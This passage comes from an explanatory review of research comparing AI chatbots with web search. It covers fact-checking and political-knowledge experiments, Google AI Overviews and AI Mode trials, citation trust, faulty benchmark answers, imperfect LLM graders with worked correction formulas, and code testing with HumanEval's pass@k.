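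A chatbot did much better in a fact-checking experiment reported in *Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026). The system, also called Althea, looks up claims on the web and in databases of professional fact-checks. In the experiment, 961 participants in the United States judged whether claims about health, politics and international affairs were supported, refuted or impossible to decide. One group saw Althea's verdict with its evidence, a second explored the evidence with Althea's guidance, a third checked the claims on their own with any websites or tools they liked, and a fourth only read unrelated news.

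Ten days later, the researchers invited everyone back to judge claims without Althea, including five that nobody had seen before.

| Group | Right at first | Returned after ten days | Right on new claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Althea's verdict and evidence | 84.0% | 70.6% | 60.8% |
| Guided use of Althea | 83.5% | 74.5% | 58.7% |
| Own search | 73.2% | 45.8% | 77.1% |
| Unrelated news | 59.1% | 67.3% | 61.4% |

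Althea's users were about 10 points more accurate than people who searched for themselves, whereas in the medical experiment people who used a model did worse. The difference between the tasks probably explains much of this. A rumour is already a complete statement, so users don't have to work out which details to report, and Althea returns one verdict instead of several possibilities. Professional fact-checkers had also already checked nearly all the claims.

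The advantage didn't last. After ten days, both groups of Althea users judged new claims no more accurately than people who had only read the news. They had also forgotten much of what they had learned about the old claims. Among those who returned, accuracy on the old claims fell from 85.2% to 57.5% for people who had seen Althea's verdict.

The high follow-up score for people who did their own searching is much less certain because fewer than half of them returned, and those who did may have been more careful or knowledgeable. Dropouts alone could explain the lead over the news group only if the missing people would have scored about 48% on average, compared with 77.1% for those who returned, which is a big difference but a possible one. Churina and colleagues report that this group stayed ahead of both Althea groups even under a worst-case assumption about the dropouts.

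The researchers also recruited the search group later than the others and didn't assign people to it at random. They kept no record of what its members looked at, so some may have used chatbots the first time or searched again during the follow-up. Oddly, the group scored higher without tools than it had with them, though the new claims were probably easier, since the news group also did better on them than on the old ones. The experiment gives good evidence that a session with Althea doesn't teach people to check claims on their own, but only weak evidence that a session of searching does.

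### Political knowledge and depth of learning

Experiments on political knowledge have found hardly any difference between chatbots and search engines. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), 1,147 people in the UK rated their agreement with true and false statements on climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid. Each person then researched two of the four topics with either a search engine or one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral), and rated the statements again.

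After doing their research, people believed the true statements more and the false ones less, by nearly the same amount with either tool. Chatbot users took slightly less time, 17.9 minutes compared with 19.8 for search engine users. In a second experiment with 1,711 people, the researchers told GPT-4o to flatter users' existing views or to argue for one side. Neither instruction had a detectable effect on what people believed.

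The similarity between the tools is less certain than the paper's title suggests. In the researchers' statistical model, the estimated effect of doing research was 0.26, and the estimated difference between the tools was 0.02, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.13. That range is wider than the one they had defined in advance as negligible, so a modest difference in either direction remains possible. The chatbots also mostly lacked web access, and many search engines now show AI summaries.

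In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey reached a similar result in the United States. They assigned people to ChatGPT, Google or no help, and asked about crime rates and vaccine safety. ChatGPT users learned more than people without help, but not substantially more than Google users. They did understand the material better.

Someone can get the facts right and still not understand a subject well enough to explain it. Melumad and Yun (2025) studied this in seven experiments with 10,462 participants, reported in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*. In the first experiment, 1,104 people read about how to plant a vegetable garden and then wrote advice for a friend (PsyPost, *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*). Those who had used a language model reported learning less deeply than those who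 had followed web links, even when both groups had received the same core facts. Melumad and Yun suggest that people learn by finding and combining sources, and that a ready-made summary removes the need to do so.

According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), 1,501 evaluators who didn't know how the writers had done their research found advice based on a language model less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy than advice based on web searches. Adding links to the chatbot's answers might not change this, because in one experiment only about a quarter of the people given links clicked on any.

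These results are compatible with those on political knowledge because the tasks differed. A good summary is enough to rate statements as true or false, as the British participants did, but the people writing gardening advice had to explain how to do something. The evaluators' ratings also don't establish that the advice was less accurate. The writers' pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice, so someone planting a real garden might read a chatbot's answer more closely and ask more questions.

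### What a better model would change

Some of these results depend on outdated models. A current chatbot with web access would be much less likely to confuse the two cargo measurements for a Toyota, and would write fewer wrong explanations of claims from Wikipedia. *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models* found that many newer search tools were substantially more accurate than Copilot on the same questions about health services, though it tested them without human users. Comparisons that found a tie with older models might now favour the chatbot.

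In the experiments with the man-eating animals and the videos, the researchers planted the errors themselves. A better model would make such errors rarer, but it would not have changed how readily people in those experiments accepted them.

The medical result depends on both the model and its users. Llama 3 named a relevant condition in 99.2% of cases when given the whole scenario, so more medical knowledge could hardly have helped its users. They needed a model that asked about missing symptoms, as a doctor would, and showed which of its suggestions mattered most. Newer models may well do this better, but Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether higher scores on medical tests will lead to better decisions by patients. Finding out would take another trial with human participants, because the simulated patients predicted so little about how real people would do.

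## Which do people find more useful, and does that track accuracy?

The medical and car-buying experiments compared people's conclusions with a reference answer. Search companies and many researchers measure usefulness more easily, by asking people what they thought of a tool or recording how they used it. Neither method requires anyone to know the right answer, so a tool can score well even when it leads people to wrong conclusions.

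### What each measure can miss

| Measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Ratings of satisfaction, quality or trust | Errors that the person didn't notice |
| Votes between two answers | Both answers may be wrong |
| Time taken | People may finish quickly because they accepted a wrong answer |
| Clicks on links | A good answer on the page makes a click unnecessary |
| Continued use, or switching to a rival | People may stay out of habit or because a tool is free |

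Clicks are especially hard to interpret. Someone who looks up the boiling point of ethanol may read it at the top of the page and leave satisfied, which search researchers call "good abandonment". Someone else may scan the links for help with a rare software fault, find nothing and give up. Neither person clicks, so their searches look the same in a log. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*, as many as 68% of Google searches in the United States ended without a click to a public website in early 2026, but that figure includes both cases.

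In *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026), human reviewers judged complete search sessions, and a program learned from their judgments to estimate success from signals a search engine can record automatically. This should work better than counting clicks, but a session can look successful even if the person left with a false answer.

### Hiding Google's AI Overviews

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, measured both clicks and satisfaction while people went about their ordinary browsing. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 US adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All of them used Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their desktop browser. They installed an extension that recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks, and the researchers assigned them at random to one of three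 groups:

- 396 people saw Google as usual.
- 374 people saw Google without AI Overviews. The extension removed each overview and moved the links up to fill the gap.
- 295 people went to AI Mode, Google's chat-style search, whenever they searched.

In the first two groups, more than 95% of people noticed no change or weren't sure whether there had been one.

The extension also recorded when Google would have shown an overview, so Agarwal and Sen could compare the same kinds of search with and without it. The trade news site PPC Land gives the figures from their June revision:

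| Searches that triggered an overview | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to websites per search, excluding ads | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Searches without such a click | 73% | 54% |

Overviews therefore cut clicks to websites by about 40%. On searches that didn't trigger an overview, the two groups behaved alike, which suggests that the extension had no other effect. Radsch (2026), in *No Cure Without Evidence?*, adds that the effect reversed when the researchers switched the groups. Neither ad clicks nor the number of searches measurably changed.

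Nearly all the lost clicks came from searches with the overview at the top of the page. Overviews lower down had no measurable effect, but Google decides where to put them, so the two groups of searches may have differed in other ways.

The experiment also shows that simply comparing searches with and without an overview exaggerates how much overviews reduce clicking. In the April draft, people who saw Google as usual clicked on nothing in 72% of searches with an overview and 50% of those without, a gap of 22 points. Hiding the overviews lowered the 72% to 54%, only 18 points. The other 4 points presumably reflect the kinds of question that trigger an overview.

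At the end of the study, participants rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of its information and how easily they found things, on scales from 1 to 5. Average ratings were about 4 on all three, with no meaningful difference between people with and without overviews. Agarwal and Sen conclude that overviews take visitors from websites without measurably improving the search experience.

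That conclusion is fair, but a general rating of Google could easily miss a small benefit. In the April draft, people without overviews made about 7.6 more website visits over the two weeks, or roughly four a week. Avoiding four visits a week might save a few minutes, which would raise few people's opinion of Google. An occasional wrong overview might not lower it either. Agarwal and Sen didn't check whether participants' answers were right.

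### Replacing the results page with AI Mode

People liked AI Mode much less than regular Google. Compared with people who saw regular Google, those who kept using AI Mode rated their satisfaction 1.14 points lower, the quality of information 1.15 points lower, and the ease of finding it 0.87 points lower. They also clicked less, 0.36 times per search compared with 0.53. Many others dropped out or installed a second extension that brought back plain web results. Agarwal and Sen treat these results as exploratory because the people who stayed probably disliked AI Mode less than those who left.

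Wang, Gleason and colleagues found something similar in *AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals Without Improving User Experience* (2026), an experiment with 1,100 people that Lazuk (2026) summarises in *Examining New Research*. The AI Mode period lasted a week, according to Dobler (2026) in *Studie*. AI Mode lowered the click-through rate, the share of searches that lead to a click on an outside website, by 18.8 percentage points. Removing both AI Mode and AI Overviews raised it by 8.8 points.

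People with AI Mode reported less trust, less satisfaction and less control over their searches. They complained about a narrower range of sources and difficulty reaching particular websites. They also spent more time on each search session. This was more likely a nuisance than a sign of interest, because they had fewer sessions and the share who used Bing, DuckDuckGo or Yahoo rose by 11.2 percentage points.

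Both experiments made people use AI Mode for everything. In Agarwal and Sen's sample, 18% of searches were navigational, where the person wanted a particular website, such as their bank's, and a written answer only gets in the way. Someone who chooses AI Mode for a complicated question may well find it useful, so the low ratings are evidence against replacing the results page with AI Mode, not against offering it alongside.

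### Google's case for AI search

Google says AI search serves people better. In documentation that Xu and colleagues quote, it says AI overviews appear where AI "adds additional benefit" beyond the ordinary results. Its executives say that clicks to websites have held steady and that people who click after reading an overview are more interested in what they find.

The experiments give little support to Google's claim. Agarwal and Sen found no difference in how long people stayed on the websites they visited or how often they left immediately. Extra searches could have kept total clicks steady, but overviews didn't make people search more in this experiment. Radsch notes that Google published no data to back its claim.

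A better argument for AI search is that people choose it. When more people got access to ChatGPT's search feature, traditional search fell by 9.4%, according to PPC Land. They presumably found ChatGPT more convenient for some questions, but its answers may not have been more accurate.

### Chat, filters or both

Allu and Kagan (2026), in *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, studied a choice that depends on taste. They asked 362 residents of New York and New Jersey to pick the most appealing event from about 4,000 listed on Ticketmaster. One group could use a simple search box and filters for date and event type, a second could only tell a chatbot what they wanted, and a third could do both. The chatbot could suggest only events from the same list.

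To find out how much people valued their choice, the researchers asked them whether they would rather have a ticket or money, for a series of sums up to $50. One person in 20 received what they had chosen for one randomly picked sum, so everyone had a reason to answer honestly.

| Average | Filters | Chat | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the chosen event | $27.93 | $24.97 | $30.44 |
| Time spent searching (minutes) | 2.75 | 3.57 | 2.91 |
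| Satisfaction with the event (out of 7) | 5.88 | 5.32 | 6.04 |

People with chat alone took longer and were less satisfied than the other two groups. They also valued their events significantly less than people who had both tools, but the $3 difference between the chat-only and filter-only groups could be due to chance. Adding chat to the filters made no significant difference on any measure.

Without a menu, chat users had to guess which events were available. They often asked for kinds that weren't listed, or searched too narrowly. They also tended to pick one of the first suggestions, apparently because typing requests tired them. Chat was worse than filters mainly for people who were browsing. Those looking for a particular artist, venue or team did equally well with either.

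Allu and Kagan got similar results with three OpenAI models, ranging from GPT-4.1 mini to GPT-5.4, so newer models didn't help. But the models only wrote replies about events that a separate program had found. A model that searched for events itself and asked people about their tastes might do better.

Satisfaction ratings and money valuations mostly agreed in this experiment. A survey is a reasonable substitute for the more elaborate test for a choice like this, because a good result is whatever the person prefers.

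### Do people prefer accurate answers?

People often have to judge answers to factual questions without knowing the facts. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied which answers they choose. Visitors to a public website typed a question, saw replies from two unnamed language models with web access, and could vote for the better one. Over seven weeks in spring 2025, the researchers collected 12,652 votes on 13 models.

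They analysed the votes with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for estimating the strength of competitors from the results of their matches. In a simplified form, with one feature of the answers added, the chance that answer A beats answer B is

P(A wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B + βx)))

Here s_A and s_B are the general strengths of the two models, and x is how much more of the feature A has, for example how many more citations. The coefficient β measures how strongly the feature goes with winning. If β is zero, the feature makes no difference. The last column below follows from the formula for two equally strong models when x is 1 on the study's standardised scale:

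| Feature | β | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answer | 0.334 | 58% |
| More citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| More citations that support the claim | 0.285 | 57% |
| More citations that are irrelevant to the claim | 0.273 | 57% |

Irrelevant citations correlated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones did. The last two rows come from a smaller sample of about 800 conversations, in which a language model compared the claims with the cited pages. These are only correlations, and answers with many irrelevant citations may have had other qualities that voters liked.

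The votes partly reflected quality. A model without web access did worse than models with it, and models that reasoned before answering generally did better. On simple factual questions, the advantage of a longer answer was less than half as large. But these made up only 19.3% of questions, and most of the others asked for things like recommendations or analysis, which often have no single right answer.

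An experiment that Aral and colleagues cite gives stronger evidence about references because the researchers assigned them at random. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 US adults answers from Google's AI Overviews on nine topics, such as gun control and vaccines. The answers had no references, valid references, or broken or invented ones. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy the answers were.

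People trusted answers more when they included references, and the researchers detected no difference between valid and invalid ones. When they looked at each of the nine topics separately, the increase in trust was clear for only three. Invalid references didn't make the answers false, since the text came from the same overviews, but readers couldn't use them to check it.

Few people open the links that come with an answer. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, links inside the overviews accounted for about 8% of clicks, or roughly 3 clicks per 100 searches with an overview. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people clicked on a cited source in only about 1% of visits. A list of links can therefore make an answer more convincing to people who never open them.

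Li and Aral also tested coloured highlights that showed how confident the model was in each part of its answer. The highlights lowered trust, even when some of them marked text the model was confident in. Yet similar warnings helped people choose correctly in the car experiment. A company choosing features by trust ratings might therefore drop a feature that helps people avoid mistakes.

### When a rating is enough

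People can judge whether a concert appeals to them or a tool is tiresome to use, so their ratings are good evidence on both. The low scores for AI Mode, for example, are a sound reason not to force it on everyone.

Ratings are much weaker evidence that an answer is true. In the car experiment, the chatbot's users rated it as highly as others rated the search engine, although it had just misled about half of them. Someone who doesn't notice an error has no reason to mark the tool down for it. A developer who wants to know whether a chatbot's answers are correct therefore has to check them against the facts.

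## Why are open factual answers hard to grade?

A factual answer can get the wrong mark because the reference answer is wrong or because the grader makes a mistake. Some questions also have no single right answer to check against.

### Faulty questions and reference answers

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions that developers often use to compare leading models. In *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues had experts check the questions, with language models attempting each one as a cross-check. They accepted only 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some repairs fixed unclear wording or faulty worked solutions, so the number of wrong reference answers may be much lower than 1,143. The faults still affected scores, as eight models gained 7 to 10 points on average with the corrected version, and 30 to 40 points on the questions where the wording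 or the reference answer had been wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from the same exam, 16 of which had reference answers that were incorrect or made no physical sense.

Other reference answers are out of date. One test from 2023 still gives China as the most populous country in the world, although India has overtaken it. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked at questions from five popular tests whose answers change over time, and compared the reference answers with what they found on the web in July 2025. Depending on the test, 24% to 64% of the reference answers no longer matched. GPT-4o-mini was marked wrong for giving the current answer on 17% to 24% of the questions. Some mismatches are probably mistakes by the researchers' search program, because about 10% of its answers failed a manual check.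 SimpleQA avoids the problem by asking only questions whose answers should never change, but that excludes much of what people want to know.

A question can also have several defensible answers. One of the physics questions uses Basquin's law, which engineers use to estimate how many times they can load a part before it breaks. Solving it requires assuming a maximum number of load cycles. The reference answer uses 10 million, but 1 million is equally standard. A model that uses 1 million loses the mark even if its reasoning is sound.

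Experts don't always agree on whether an answer is correct. Zhai and colleagues left some questions as uncertain partly because experts disagreed, and the four physicians who graded GPT-4's answers about gynaecological cancers barely agreed on accuracy. Averaging their marks doesn't show which physician was right.

### True answers that mislead

Suppose someone who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen would help a sore knee. The chatbot replies that ibuprofen reduces pain and swelling, and that pharmacies sell it without a prescription. Both claims are true, so the reply has a precision of 100%. But it leaves out that taking ibuprofen with warfarin can cause serious bleeding. SAFE's recall measure wouldn't necessarily detect this omission, because it doesn't account for which facts are most important.

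*The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) studied such omissions in discussions among language models about news stories. The researchers split each story into atomic facts and checked which ones remained after the discussion. Even when many facts remained, a reader could get a badly wrong picture of the event if caveats or counter-evidence were lost.

Researchers have methods for finding omissions, but using them requires knowing what the text should include. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) tests summaries by altering one chosen fact in the source document and measuring how much this lowers the probability that a language model assigns to the summary. If the probability barely changes, the summary probably left that fact out. An open question has no source document or list of facts that the answer must include.

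### The cost of checking everything

In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people took about 2.5 minutes to check one claim against Wikipedia paragraphs. At that speed, one person would need about two years of full-time work to check the 98,020 claims that Xu and colleagues extracted from AI Overviews. Xu and colleagues therefore used a language model to check the claims and checked only a small sample by hand.

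### What an imperfect grader does to a score

Suppose a chatbot answers a share *p* of the questions correctly. The grader accepts a share *s* of the right answers and, by mistake, a share *f* of the wrong ones. The chatbot's measured score is then

measured score = ps + (1 − p)f

Take a grader that accepts 98% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. It marks 1,000 answers from each of two chatbots, one with a true accuracy of 91% and the other with 95%:

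| | True accuracy 91% | True accuracy 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 910 | 950 |
| Right answers accepted | 892 | 931 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 18 | 10 |
| Measured score | 91.0% | 94.1% |

The score of 91.0% is almost exactly right, but only because the grader rejected 18 right answers and accepted 18 wrong ones, and these errors cancel out. The better chatbot gave fewer wrong answers that the grader could accept and more right ones that it could reject, so its score is too low.

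The grader shrinks the gap between the chatbots from 4 points to about 3.1. A chatbot's measured accuracy is f + (s − f)p, where p is its true accuracy and s and f are the shares of right and wrong answers the grader accepts. The grader therefore multiplies every true gap by s − f, which is 0.78 here. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a grader scores weak systems too high and strong ones too low. Scores are too high when true accuracy is below f ÷ (f + 1 − s), or about 91% in this example, and too low when it is above that. For a grader that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, the threshold is 75%.

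As long as *s* and *f* are the same for both chatbots, and *s* is larger than *f*, the better one still comes out ahead. But one chatbot's mistakes may be harder to spot than another's, perhaps because it surrounds them with plausible detail. Suppose the grader accepts 98% of right answers from either chatbot:

| True accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Measured score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 89.2% |
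| 88% | 40% | 91.0% |

The less accurate chatbot now wins. Adding more questions wouldn't help, because the grader would keep making the same kind of mistake.

### Correcting the score

If *s* and *f* are known, the formula can be turned round to recover the true accuracy:

p = (measured score − f) ÷ (s − f)

For the chatbot that scored 94.1%, this gives (0.941 − 0.2) ÷ 0.78, or 95%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for tests that use a language model as the grader.

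Researchers have to estimate *s* and *f* by comparing the grader's marks with people's marks on a sample of answers. If the chatbot is good, few of those answers are wrong, so *f* is especially hard to estimate precisely. A random sample of 100 answers from a chatbot with 95% accuracy contains only about five wrong ones. If the grader accepts one of the five, the best estimate of *f* is 20%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 72%. Over that range, the chatbot's corrected score could be anything from 85% to 96%.

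Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample first, then adding more right or more wrong answers, whichever would reduce the uncertainty more. In one example, the grader accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. They still needed about 200 human-labelled answers, half right and half wrong, to get an interval 10 points wide, which is often more than the gap between leading chatbots.

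The correction is also very sensitive to errors when *s* and *f* are close (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). If a grader accepts 60% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, the formula divides by 0.1, so a 1-point error in the measured score becomes a 10-point error in the corrected one.

Researchers can use the same *s* and *f* for several chatbots only if the grader treats them all alike. In the example where the weaker chatbot scored higher, using an *f* of 20% for both would give corrected scores of 88.7% and 91.1%, and the weaker chatbot would still rank higher.

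*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to an automatic judge that decided whether two comments on a scientific paper made the same point. The judge recognised 61 of 70 matching pairs and wrongly accepted 3 of 94 non-matching pairs. The researchers used these rates to correct results for 65,704 pairs, but their labelled sample contained no pairs in which humans had written both comments. They say the rates plausibly hold for those pairs too, but this is untested.

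Knowing how often a judge misses failures doesn't always make it possible to correct its count. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge for AI agents that handle customers' transactions, which caught only about a fifth of the known patterns of failure. For one batch of conversations it reported no failures. Dividing that count by a fifth to adjust for the misses still gives zero, so only people who read the conversations could find out how many failures it had missed.

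### Language models as graders

Language models grade best when the task is mostly comparing texts. OpenAI's grader for SimpleQA, which compares each answer with a short reference answer, almost always agreed with people. Xu and colleagues estimate that their model labelled 95.6% of claims correctly, after allowing for how common each label was. These checks are encouraging, but in both cases the researchers were among the checkers, who were judging whether texts matched rather than deciding, as experts, whether a medical answer was right.

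A model that grades from memory is riskier because it may make the same factual errors as the chatbot. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. This was more common when the models were individually accurate or came from the same developer. Part of the reason may be that some wrong options are more plausible than others. A grader that shares the chatbot's error will accept the false answer. A developer's grader may therefore have a higher *f* for that developer's own chatbots than for a rival's, and this difference can reverse a ranking.

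A panel of graders helps less when its members make the same mistakes. If three graders each accept 20% of wrong answers, and their errors are independent, a majority will accept only about 10%. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority will still accept 20%. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found shared errors in many different panels of language models, and more accurate models weren't necessarily more independent. The researchers propose giving less weight to agreement among models that tend to err together. They tested which of two responses the models preferred, rather than whether factual answers were true, but the same arithmetic applies to grading facts.

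Grading with another type of program may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper "decision models" at marking work against a list of criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the errors that one decision model had made with high confidence. The human raters sometimes disagreed with each other, so some of these shared errors may come from doubtful human marks rather than from the programs.

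Graders also find it harder to notice what an answer leaves out, and they are sometimes told not to mention it. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) prints the instructions that developers gave a judge for checking AI-written notes of medical consultations. Under these instructions, leaving out information from the consultation is not an error, so a note that omitted a patient's allergy could pass. The rule makes sense for a judge that looks only for made-up statements, but the judge's pass rate can't show that the notes are safe to rely on.

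Graders may also favour long or confident answers. Human voters in Search Arena tended to choose the longer of two answers, and a model with the same bias would grade a wordy chatbot's mistakes less strictly. A short reference answer should limit this bias, because the grader only has to look for a name or a date.

### When disagreement doesn't matter

Search researchers have long known that people disagree about which pages are relevant, but they usually argue that the disagreement hardly affects which search system comes out best. The best-known evidence comes from *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000), which used test collections from TREC.

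In one part of that work, three people judged documents for each of 50 topics. *Overview of EIREX 2010* (2012) reports their agreement as the number of documents they all called relevant divided by the number that at least one of them did. This ranged from only 0.30 to 0.49. Yet the search systems ranked in nearly the same order whichever person's judgements Voorhees used. Slides from TREC give an average Kendall correlation of 0.938 between the rankings, which means that only about 3% of pairs of systems swapped order on average.

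The grader formula helps explain why. A strict assessor accepts fewer documents from every system, which lowers all the scores but doesn't change their ranking. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments* (2024) found that human assessors were stricter than a language model, but both ranked 77 entries from 19 teams in much the same order.

Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, repeated Voorhees's experiment with 43 queries from 2019. The assessors had no description of what each searcher wanted, so they had to guess. For the query "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" (dysarthria is a speech disorder), one assessor imagined a patient's sibling wondering what to expect. Another imagined a medical reader who already knew the definitions, and rejected nearly every passage. Their agreement was close to chance.

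The rankings were again stable overall, with an average correlation of 0.897, but systems that used GPT-4o to reorder the results of a simple keyword search fell significantly under the new judgements. The best systems scored 0.78 to 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect, nearly matching human assessors, who reached about 0.81 when scored as if they were search systems. Above that level, a higher score might only mean that a system has learned the original assessors' preferences.

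The number of relevance levels also matters. Early studies mostly asked whether a document was relevant. According to *Predicting Relevance based on Assessor Disagreement* (2015), Carterette and Soboroff found in 2010 that disagreement did affect comparisons between systems when assessors used several levels.

Voorhees's result therefore offers some reassurance to anyone ranking many systems of very different quality. It helps much less in comparing two leading chatbots whose scores are a few points apart, especially if the grader finds one chatbot's errors harder to spot. A stable ranking also doesn't show how often any of the systems is right, which matters more than the ranking to a patient deciding whether to trust a chatbot.

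### How the choice of questions changes the result

Grading isn't the only source of conflicting results. It takes no expert to see whether Google shows an AI Overview, but three studies of searches in the United States got very different answers when they counted:

| Study | Queries | Searches with an overview |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches, March and April 2026 | 13.7% |
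| Agarwal and Sen | Participants' own searches, January and February 2026 | 42% |
| Aral and colleagues | Fixed set from nine collections of queries, 2025 | 67% |

Agarwal and Sen think their figure is lower than that of Aral and colleagues probably because the two studies used different queries. The dates are unlikely to explain the gap. When Aral and colleagues ran identical queries in 2024 and 2025, the US figure rose from 42% to 67%, so later studies should, if anything, have found more overviews. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026), which used a different set of 499 English queries, got an overview 97% of the time.

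The mix of queries matters so much because questions trigger overviews far more often than other queries do. Only about 8% of the queries that Xu and colleagues used began with a question word such as "how" or "is". If half of them had, overviews would have appeared for about 37% of queries instead of 13.7%, even if Google treated each kind exactly as it does now. Longer queries also triggered overviews more often, with rates of 3.4% for two-word queries and 58.1% for queries of six words or more.

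The mix of questions can also decide which chatbot looks more accurate. Take two made-up chatbots, C and D, and a grader that never makes a mistake:

| | Chatbot C | Chatbot D |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions right | 98% | 94% |
| Obscure questions right | 40% | 60% |
| Score if 5% of questions are obscure | 95.1% | 92.3% |
| Score if 50% of questions are obscure | 69% | 77% |

D would score higher on a test made up mostly of obscure questions, like SimpleQA, but C would give more right answers to someone who asks mainly everyday questions.

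## Why does running a program give a clearer verdict?

A grader can run a program and compare its output with the expected output, but has to work out what a factual answer means and then find out whether it is true.

### From task to verdict

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks that later tests have widely imitated. One task asks for a function (a small, reusable piece of a program) that returns "True" if a number is prime and "False" if it isn't. Codex, the OpenAI model they were testing, gave this answer:

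```python
def is_prime(n):
    for i in range(2, n):
        if n % i == 0:
            return False
    return True
```

The function divides *n* by every whole number from 2 to *n* − 1. If any of them divides it exactly, the function returns "False", and otherwise "True". This matches what most people remember about prime numbers, so a reader could easily accept it. Three tests are enough to catch the mistake:

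| Test | Expected output | Actual output | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| is_prime(11) | True | True | Pass |
| is_prime(4) | False | False | Pass |
| is_prime(1) | False | True | Fail |

Mathematicians don't count 1 as a prime. When *n* is 1, the function has no numbers to try, so it goes straight to the last line and returns "True". Codex often got this wrong, even though the task description gave this case as an example. Of the eight random answers that Chen and colleagues print, three were correct, four failed on the number 1, and one contained no solution.

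The whole procedure has five steps:

1. The model receives the task, usually with a description and a few examples.
2. It writes a program.
3. The tester runs the program in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of a computer, because untested code could delete files or attack other machines.
4. A test suite that the model hasn't seen feeds inputs to the program and compares the outputs with the expected ones. HumanEval has 7.7 tests per task on average.
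5. The program passes if every output matches, and fails otherwise.

Running a program tests it without anyone having to read it. Researchers used to compare a program's text with a reference solution, but this works badly because very different programs can do the same job. One of Codex's correct answers tries only odd divisors up to the square root of *n* and looks nothing like the others. Another closely resembles the wrong answer above but adds a check for the number 1. When Chen and colleagues scored programs by how much their text overlapped with the reference, wrong programs often scored higher than right ones.

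HumanEval's tasks are about as difficult as easy job-interview questions, so they no longer challenge leading models much. Researchers still use its procedure, for example in *CodeForge-MA* (2026), but tests have become far more ambitious. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes MirrorCode, a test developed with the evaluation organisation METR, in which models program on their own for weeks at a time.

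### The chance that one of several attempts passes

A model may write a different program each time, so researchers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts passes. Suppose a model writes *n* programs for a task and *c* of them pass. A tester who picks *k* of them at random has C(n, k) possible groups to choose from. Of these, C(n − c, k) contain only failures. The share of groups with at least one success is therefore

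pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

If three of ten programs pass, 21 of the 45 possible pairs contain two failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or 53%. The score for a whole test is the average over its tasks.

This estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions. Each group of *k* programs scores 1 if it contains a success and 0 if it doesn't. Because a group is *k* independent attempts by the model, its score averages out to the true pass@k over many repetitions. The formula gives the average score of all possible groups, so it is also right on average, and it varies less than the score of a single group.

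A tempting shortcut is to treat *c*/*n* as the chance that an attempt passes, and calculate 1 − (1 − c/n)^k. Chen and colleagues show that this gives results that are too low on average. Suppose each attempt has a 50% chance of passing, so the true pass@2 is 75%, and the tester has only two programs to go on:

| Programs that pass | Chance of this happening | Shortcut | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
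| 0 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| 2 | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | | 62.5% | 75% |

The shortcut goes wrong when one program passes and one fails, because it allows for drawing the same failed program twice.

Codex solved 28.8% of the tasks with one attempt and 70.2% with 100, but the higher figure is useful only if someone can find the program that works. A version of Codex with extra training solved 37.7% with one attempt. When the researchers generated 100 attempts and kept the one to which the model gave the highest average probability, the share rose to 44.5%, compared with 77.5% when they used the tests to choose.

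Factual answers rarely come with such a test. If someone asks a chatbot 100 times where an obscure boxer was born, the right town may well be among the answers, but that person has no quick way to tell which one is right.

### What makes a domain verifiable

Programs are easier to grade than most answers because they largely meet five conditions:

- People agree beforehand on what counts as right.
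- The check is cheap and fast.
- It gives the same verdict each time.
- The verdict doesn't depend on how persuasive the answer sounds.
- Graders have no need to debate the result.

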